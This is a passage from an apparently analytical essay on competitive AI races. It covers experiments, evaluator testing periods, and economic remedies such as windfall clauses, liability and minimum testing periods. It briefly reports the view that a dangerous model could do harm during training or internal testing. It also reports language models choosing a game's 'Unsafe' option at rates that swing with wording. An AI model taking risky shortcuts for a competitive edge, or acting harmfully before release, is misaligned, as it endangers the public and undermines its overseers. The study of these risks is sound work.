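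A winner that had used Unsafe development might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A company that finished behind did not face this risk. Two companies that always chose Safe would expect 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe instead, each would expect 61 points when the maximum risk was 10%, 27 when it was 60% and 7 when it was 90%.

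Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% risk than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. A separate measure of each person's willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. By contrast, in Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, where players tend to copy strategies that earn more, Unsafe choices fall from 98% at 60% risk to 2% at 90% risk under the main setting. The model resembles the data only when it allows much more random behaviour.

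After these null results, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the fitted odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an Unsafe move by the opponent as after a Safe one. People who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

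The evidence that falling behind made people take risks is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for the first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Earlier moves also influence both a player's position and their next choice, so these patterns don't establish that position affects choice.

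Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition adds to risk-taking. It does show that people may respond more to a rival's last move than to the odds they face. The launch game assumes that players calculate the odds correctly, and these results suggest caution about that assumption, at least for people new to a game.

### The same race played by language models

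In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* repeated the game with language models. Researchers compared 60 runs by each of seven models with the records of 340 people. This table gives the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

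Most models behaved more extremely than the average person, and each model's behaviour varied less than people's did. A computer analysis sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, but every run by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. That model almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while people's choices changed far less with the risk.

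GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its opponent's last move, which best predicted people's choices, only weakly predicted the model's. Adding players didn't steadily raise or lower the rate of Unsafe choices. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so these results don't isolate the effect of an extra rival.

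Wording strongly affected the models' choices. Telling a model that its company's executive liked risk rather than avoided it raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. In a separate test of understanding, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the game's rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and correctly calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. This doesn't show that the stronger models misunderstood the game, but a modeller who simulates a race with language models should test their understanding and vary the wording before treating their moves as strategic choices.

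### How long companies test AI models

Records of AI releases include a few testing periods but no probabilities of success. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the published periods during which outside evaluators could examine models before release. It covers the independent evaluators METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, as well as government institutes in Britain and the United States. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list is a guide to the companies' own documents, not a substitute for them.

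| Model and release | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About one week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Seven days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | British institute | Access seven days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | British institute | Eight days |
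| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | British institute | Three working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |

All of these periods are shorter than the 20 working days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out as a suitable minimum for most serious risks. Some were too short for the work evaluators wanted to do. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

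The testing times in the list don't decline steadily. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 almost a year later. SecureBio's eight days on biological risks also aren't directly comparable with METR's three weeks on autonomous abilities, because the work is different. Companies didn't publish the length of many other tests, which could have been shorter or longer. In July 2026, however, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some evaluators were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

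### Why a short test does not reveal a race

Launch dates inferred directly from these periods depend partly on which evaluator's testing period the modeller uses. If 20 working days counted as complete testing, METR's three weeks with GPT-5 would correspond to a launch at 0.75 and a leader's share of 0.67. For Claude Opus 4.6, the British institute's three days would correspond to a launch at 0.15, and the American institute's week to one at 0.25. No two-player launch game with a fixed total and equally fast players can produce a launch at 0.15, since even winner-takes-all gives 0.50. A launch that early would require six or seven equally fast developers, or some other reason for haste.

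The larger problem is that outside evaluators do only part of the testing. Companies also run their own tests, and evaluators may see an early version of a model that later changes. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal tests, so public release is no longer the important barrier. Some evaluators want to start work during training for that reason. If companies agreed, the final testing period could get shorter while total testing increased.

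Causes other than rivalry can make tests short or limited. Axios lists the cost of computing power and limits on how many questions evaluators can put to a model in a given time. Because access is voluntary, evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies they examine, according to Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher. A company that dislikes outside scrutiny might allow only a brief evaluation even if it had no competitors. Diminishing returns or a shrinking market can also make a lone developer stop testing early.

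To separate these causes, a researcher needs an estimate of what the same company would have done without a close rival. Hill and Stein used structural-genomics groups for this purpose in biology. Suppose an AI company cuts testing from 30 days to 10 for products with close competitors, and from 30 days to 20 for products with none. If the two kinds of product are otherwise alike, rivalry accounts for 10 of the 20 days lost in the first group, although a researcher who looked only at that group would attribute all 20 to rivalry.

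Researchers could also examine how companies respond to unexpected news about competitors. If a company brings a planned release forward after learning that a rival is nearly ready, but leaves its other releases alone, fear of being second is a plausible cause. If it shortens all of its tests at the same time, better testing tools or a shortage of computing power may explain the change. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need the original release plans and the dates on which the company learned about its rivals, and miclchen's list includes neither.

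## Using the model to judge a remedy

A remedy for early deployment has to change either the players' payoffs or the dates on which they may launch. To test a proposal, the modeller identifies which term it changes, solves the game again and checks which players could avoid it. In the winner-takes-all launch game, for example, the first launch comes at 0.50 and fails half the time. Any of the following would delay that launch to 0.90, where it fails one time in ten.

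| Remedy | What it changes | Size needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prize sharing | The rewards for first and second place | A successful leader gives the follower 44.4% of the prize |
| Liability | The leader's payoff after a failed launch | A payment of eight times the prize |
| Minimum testing period | The earliest permitted launch | 90% of the full testing time |

If a failed launch did damage worth 3 to the public, each remedy would cut the expected damage from 1.5 to 0.3.

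### Sharing the prize

With a fixed total, the launch date is 1/(2k), where k is the leader's share, so a date of 0.9 requires a share of 0.556. The first delays reduce a successful leader's reward the most. Moving the launch from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces it by 16.7% of the prize, while moving it from 0.9 to 1 reduces it by only another 5.6%.

The effect of giving away part of the prize depends on who receives it. If the winner always had to give 44.4% to the loser, even a loser whose launch had failed, both players would be sure of 44.4% and would race for the rest under winner-takes-all. The launch date doesn't depend on the size of the prize, so it would return to 0.50. A promise to give 44.4% to charity has the same weakness in this game, because one player always wins in the end and the charity gets its money however early the first launch comes.

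A player also loses by promising to share when its rival makes no such promise. The first launch comes at 0.64, but the player who made the promise expects 0.36 and its rival expects 0.64.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack, adds a windfall clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race, in which teams trade safety for speed. Under such a clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI developers commit to donating much of any extremely large profit to charity. The promise can work in this race because a disaster destroys the donation along with the prize, which gives every firm that values the donation a stake in the winner's safety.

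Let τ be the fraction of the prize that the winner donates and f the firms' dislike of the donation, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If the winner's safety level is s and the enmity between firms is e, the payoffs are:

winner: s(1 − τf)

loser: s[(1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − f)].

A clause has the same effect on the firms' behavior as lowering their enmity from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τf). Without a clause, if e is 0.5 and the leader is 0.25 ahead in ability, the leader chooses a safety level of 50%. If the firms pledge half the prize (τ = 0.5) and f is 0.2, the effective enmity falls to 0.28 and the leader chooses 90%. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.81 and the loser's from 0.25 to 0.59.

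Bova and colleagues let the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm pays alone. Each firm then only has to compare everyone signing with no one signing. In their typical case, with two firms that don't yet know who is ahead, each expects a payoff of about 0.58 without a clause. If they pledge the whole prize, the winner takes full precautions and each firm expects 1 − f, so both gain if f is below 0.42. With five firms the race is more dangerous and each expects only 0.33 without a clause, so the limit on f rises to 0.67. They would then sign even if they liked the donation less than a rival's victory.

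A firm may want to leave once it learns that it is ahead. Bova and colleagues conclude that this would be rare, but their formulas support a narrower claim. If the firms have pledged everything and f is 0.2, the leader gets 0.8 under the clause. It would do better without the clause if its lead were large enough that it would choose a safety level above 80% anyway. With two firms, this happens 64% of the time. The clause is most credible when the race is close, which is also when it adds most to safety.

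The model assumes that the winner pays. The paper acknowledges that a firm with enormous profits might be able to obstruct the courts, and by then the firm has nothing to gain from keeping its word. If the launch game's players think a successful leader is only 50% likely to hand over the promised 44.4%, the first launch comes at 0.64 instead of 0.90. A second problem is that when an outsider is certain to arrive, the two developers wait for each other if the leader's share is below 0.75.

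*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats a windfall clause as a payment to the second mover. In Tan's race between two states, where π is the chance that the system is safe, I the cost of deployment and D each state's loss in a disaster, the follower's share has to reach

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).

In the earlier example, with a cost of 1, an 80% chance of safety and a loss of 10 for each state if AGI proves unsafe, S* is 40%. If each state would lose 100 instead, S* is 49%. At a 40% share, neither state prefers leading until AGI is worth 6.25, the same value at which a planner who counted both states' losses would deploy. Giving the 40% to a cause that neither state valued would raise the threshold only from 1.25 to 2.08, because coming second would still bring no reward.

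Nobody can observe π or D, so Tan suggests setting the share too high rather than too low. Each state might then wait for the other to deploy, but waiting would only postpone the benefits.

### Making the developer pay for failure

Suppose that in the winner-takes-all launch game a player whose launch fails must pay G. The leader expects t − (1 − t)G and the follower 1 − t, so the launch date is

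t* = (1 + G)/(2 + G).

If G equals the public's damage of 3, the first launch comes at 0.8 and the expected damage falls from 1.5 to 0.6. Liability also gives the players a joint reason to slow down, because each now expects 0.2 from the race but would expect 0.5 if both tested until time 1.

Full liability can be too much when a developer collects only part of the benefit. Choi and colleagues derive the right amount for a single firm that earns 1 from a safe system. Consumers gain C, and an unsafe system, which has probability λ, does total damage D to society. Over one period, the firm gains from deploying if 1 − λ is greater than λL, where L is its liability. Society gains if (1 − λ)(1 + C) is greater than λD. These conditions are identical when

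L = D/(1 + C).

If the firm gains 1, consumers gain 2 and the damage is 12, the firm's liability L should be 4. The firm then deploys when the risk is below 20%, which is also the best limit for society. If it were liable for all 12, it would deploy only when the risk was below 7.7%, because it would bear all of the harm but collect only a third of the benefit.

The rule also aligns the joint profit of two firms with society's interest, but either firm may still launch early to take market share from the other. The earlier example of a race driven by fear of missing out already had a liability of 4. In that example, with perfect tests and a first mover's share of 0.8, waiting would be the only equilibrium if liability were above 4.35. If it were above 5.25, waiting would be the only equilibrium whatever the first mover's share.

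When tests are imperfect, this extra liability blocks some launches that would benefit society. A firm launches a system that has passed its test only if the remaining risk is below 1/(1 + L), so raising L from 4 to 5.25 lowers that limit from 20% to 16%. Choi and colleagues prefer to reduce the first mover's advantage, for example through public support for open-weight models. Where that isn't enough, they favour direct regulation of deployment.

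Tan instead finds that in the race between two states, the leader must face a private liability of 2D, where D is the loss to each state, to delay deployment until the planner's threshold. When D is 10, a liability of 20 raises the value at which the states prefer to lead from 1.25 to 6.25.

Part of the difference is notation, since D is society's whole loss in Choi and colleagues' rule but only one state's loss in Tan's. The rest arises because the players face different choices. A lone firm chooses between deploying and not deploying, so any loss of its own already discourages it from deploying. A state in Tan's race chooses between deploying and letting its rival deploy, so its own loss cancels out and the liability alone has to cover the harm to both states. Choi and colleagues also lower the liability to allow for benefits to consumers, whom Tan's model leaves out.

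A liability of 2D does less than Tan claims. At a value of 6.25, the leader and the follower both still expect to lose 2, and the leader breaks even only at 8.75. The liability raises the values at which a state prefers to lead and at which it breaks even by the same amount, so the range in which a state deploys at a loss stays equally wide. Sharing 40% of the prize eliminates that range.

Liability is also limited by what a developer owns. If neither player in the launch game could pay more than 1, the first launch would come at 0.67 however large a sum they were liable for. Expected damage would be 1, compared with 0.6 under full liability for damage of 3.

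No court would be left to collect the liability after a disaster that nobody survived, so Tan wants developers to place money with an independent custodian before they deploy. A developer would forfeit this deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. The deposit could therefore be much smaller than the liability in Tan's formula, which the developer pays only if the system is unsafe. The chance of that is 20% in the example, so always forfeiting a deposit of 4 would deter an uncertified launch as much as a liability of 20 does in the formula.

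Tan accepts that nobody could deposit enough to cover global ruin, and expects the deposit scheme to work best for severe accidents that people survive. A developer might still give up its deposit to win a large enough prize. The scheme also needs both a certifier who can recognise an unsafe system and an authority that can hold a state's money.

### Requiring a minimum period of testing

A ban on launches before 0.9 removes the earlier launch dates without changing the payoffs. Both players then try to launch at 0.9, and each still expects a payoff of 0.5, so neither loses anything if both accept the rule.

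If the rule binds only one of two players, the exempt player can test for longer, because nobody can overtake it before 0.9. It launches just before that date and expects a payoff of 0.9, leaving 0.1 for the player who obeys the rule. The first launch is still nearly as safe as if the rule bound both, but the prize usually goes to the exempt player. With two exempt players and one bound by the rule, the exempt players race each other and the first launch comes at 0.47. A liability of eight times the prize leads to the same launch dates if the exempt players have no money to pay it.

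A long testing period does more harm when an outsider will arrive whatever the players do. The two developers who faced an outsider certain to arrive beat it 37.5% of the time, but they would beat it only about 10% of the time if they had to test until 0.9. The harm therefore depends on how the length of the period compares with the size of the lead. In the earlier example, no Chinese rival could overtake the American developer for four months, so the European Union's period of 20 working days would not let a rival overtake it.

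The regulator can require a minimum number of days of testing or a minimum level of safety. These rules are equivalent in the launch game when the players are equally fast. Suppose instead that one player tests at half the other's speed. If both may launch at time 0.9, both try to, and the first launch fails about a third of the time because the slower system is only 45% likely to work. If each system must instead be 90% likely to work, the slower player can't launch until time 1.8. The faster player can then finish testing at time 1 without being beaten to launch, and its launch never fails, so the slower player would have good reason to oppose the safety standard.

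A compulsory wait after testing, such as the freeze some regulators impose while they review a product, has less effect. The delay reduces the value of the leader's income and the follower's by the same factor, which cancels out when firms compare the two. They therefore submit the same systems on the same dates and release them later. Qi argues that the wait makes firms submit earlier and at lower quality, but this doesn't follow from the payoffs in the paper. The wait improves safety only if the reviewers can find faults and refuse permission.

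### Giving defenders the system first

A developer can also release a system to some users before others. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, study this for AI systems that find security flaws. Such systems help both people who repair software and people who attack it. In their model, one laboratory decides how many weeks defenders will have a new system before attackers get it.

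Defenders and attackers then race over each flaw. A defender has to find it, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine more weeks to install everywhere. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build a tool that exploits it, or work backwards from a shipped patch. Each side attempts one step a week, with a chance of success that depends on its AI model. A step with a 25% chance of success takes four weeks on average.

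The paper estimates these average times per flaw for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and its more capable successor, Claude Mythos Preview. The estimates leave out the attacker's option of working backwards from a patch.

| Who has the new model | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has a working tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Everybody | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defenders only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

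A general release of the new model speeds up both sides but widens the attackers' lead. On average, defenders finish first only if they alone have the model.

The laboratory weighs this benefit against a cost for every week it holds the model back from general release. With two flaws to repair, the best head start is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. With one flaw, it is 12 weeks. The exact length means little, because Landolt and colleagues had to choose the weekly cost themselves and took the success rates from a panel of five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1. The case for some head start is stronger, because having one remained the best choice in 95% of trials for this pair of models when they varied the rates to reflect disagreement within the panel.

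Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Mozilla reportedly used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the public release.

Staged access reduces the harm that a release does on a given date, but not the reward for being first. The model also leaves out rival developers, who could cut the head start short. If the best open-weight models are four months behind the best closed ones, as Epoch AI estimates, attackers could download a comparable system about seven weeks before a 24-week head start ended. If early access also wins customers, developers may race to offer it.

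According to *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, stronger liability makes defenders do more work, but attackers who expect a repair hurry to strike before it is made. The extra spending on defence can then exceed the harm it prevents, so partial liability may be best. Heavier liability is justified when staged access gives defenders a longer head start, because they can do the extra work while attackers have no access.

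### When one company delays alone

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Everybody else would therefore gain only about 5% to 7% of the time Anthropic gave up.

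It is plausible that a delay would have only a small effect even if no other company reacts to it. If a rival would reach the dangerous capability three days after Anthropic, a six-week delay by Anthropic postpones the capability's arrival by only three days. If the rival is already ahead, the delay doesn't postpone it at all.

Other companies may change their own launch dates if they were hurrying because of Anthropic. In a winner-takes-all launch game with two players and a year of testing, the first launch comes in week 26. If one player starts six weeks late and its rival knows this, the first launch moves to week 29. The late player's expected payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.44, and the first launch becomes safer only if the rival is the one to launch first. With five players, the same delay moves the first launch by only about three days, because the other four are still racing one another.

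A delay has no such effect on a rival that doesn't believe in it or can't see it. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, so a competitor can't easily tell how far the company has slowed. The effect may be larger on companies that copy Anthropic's models, since they will have to wait longer for the next one.

Anthropic's six-week delay could matter most to rivals that would prefer to slow down if others did. It is better evidence of the company's preferences than a conference remark, because the company gives something up by delaying, although six weeks may be too small a sacrifice to prove much. If every leading developer responded by delaying its own work by six weeks, dangerous capabilities would also arrive about six weeks later, which is at least 14 times the estimated effect of Anthropic's delay alone.
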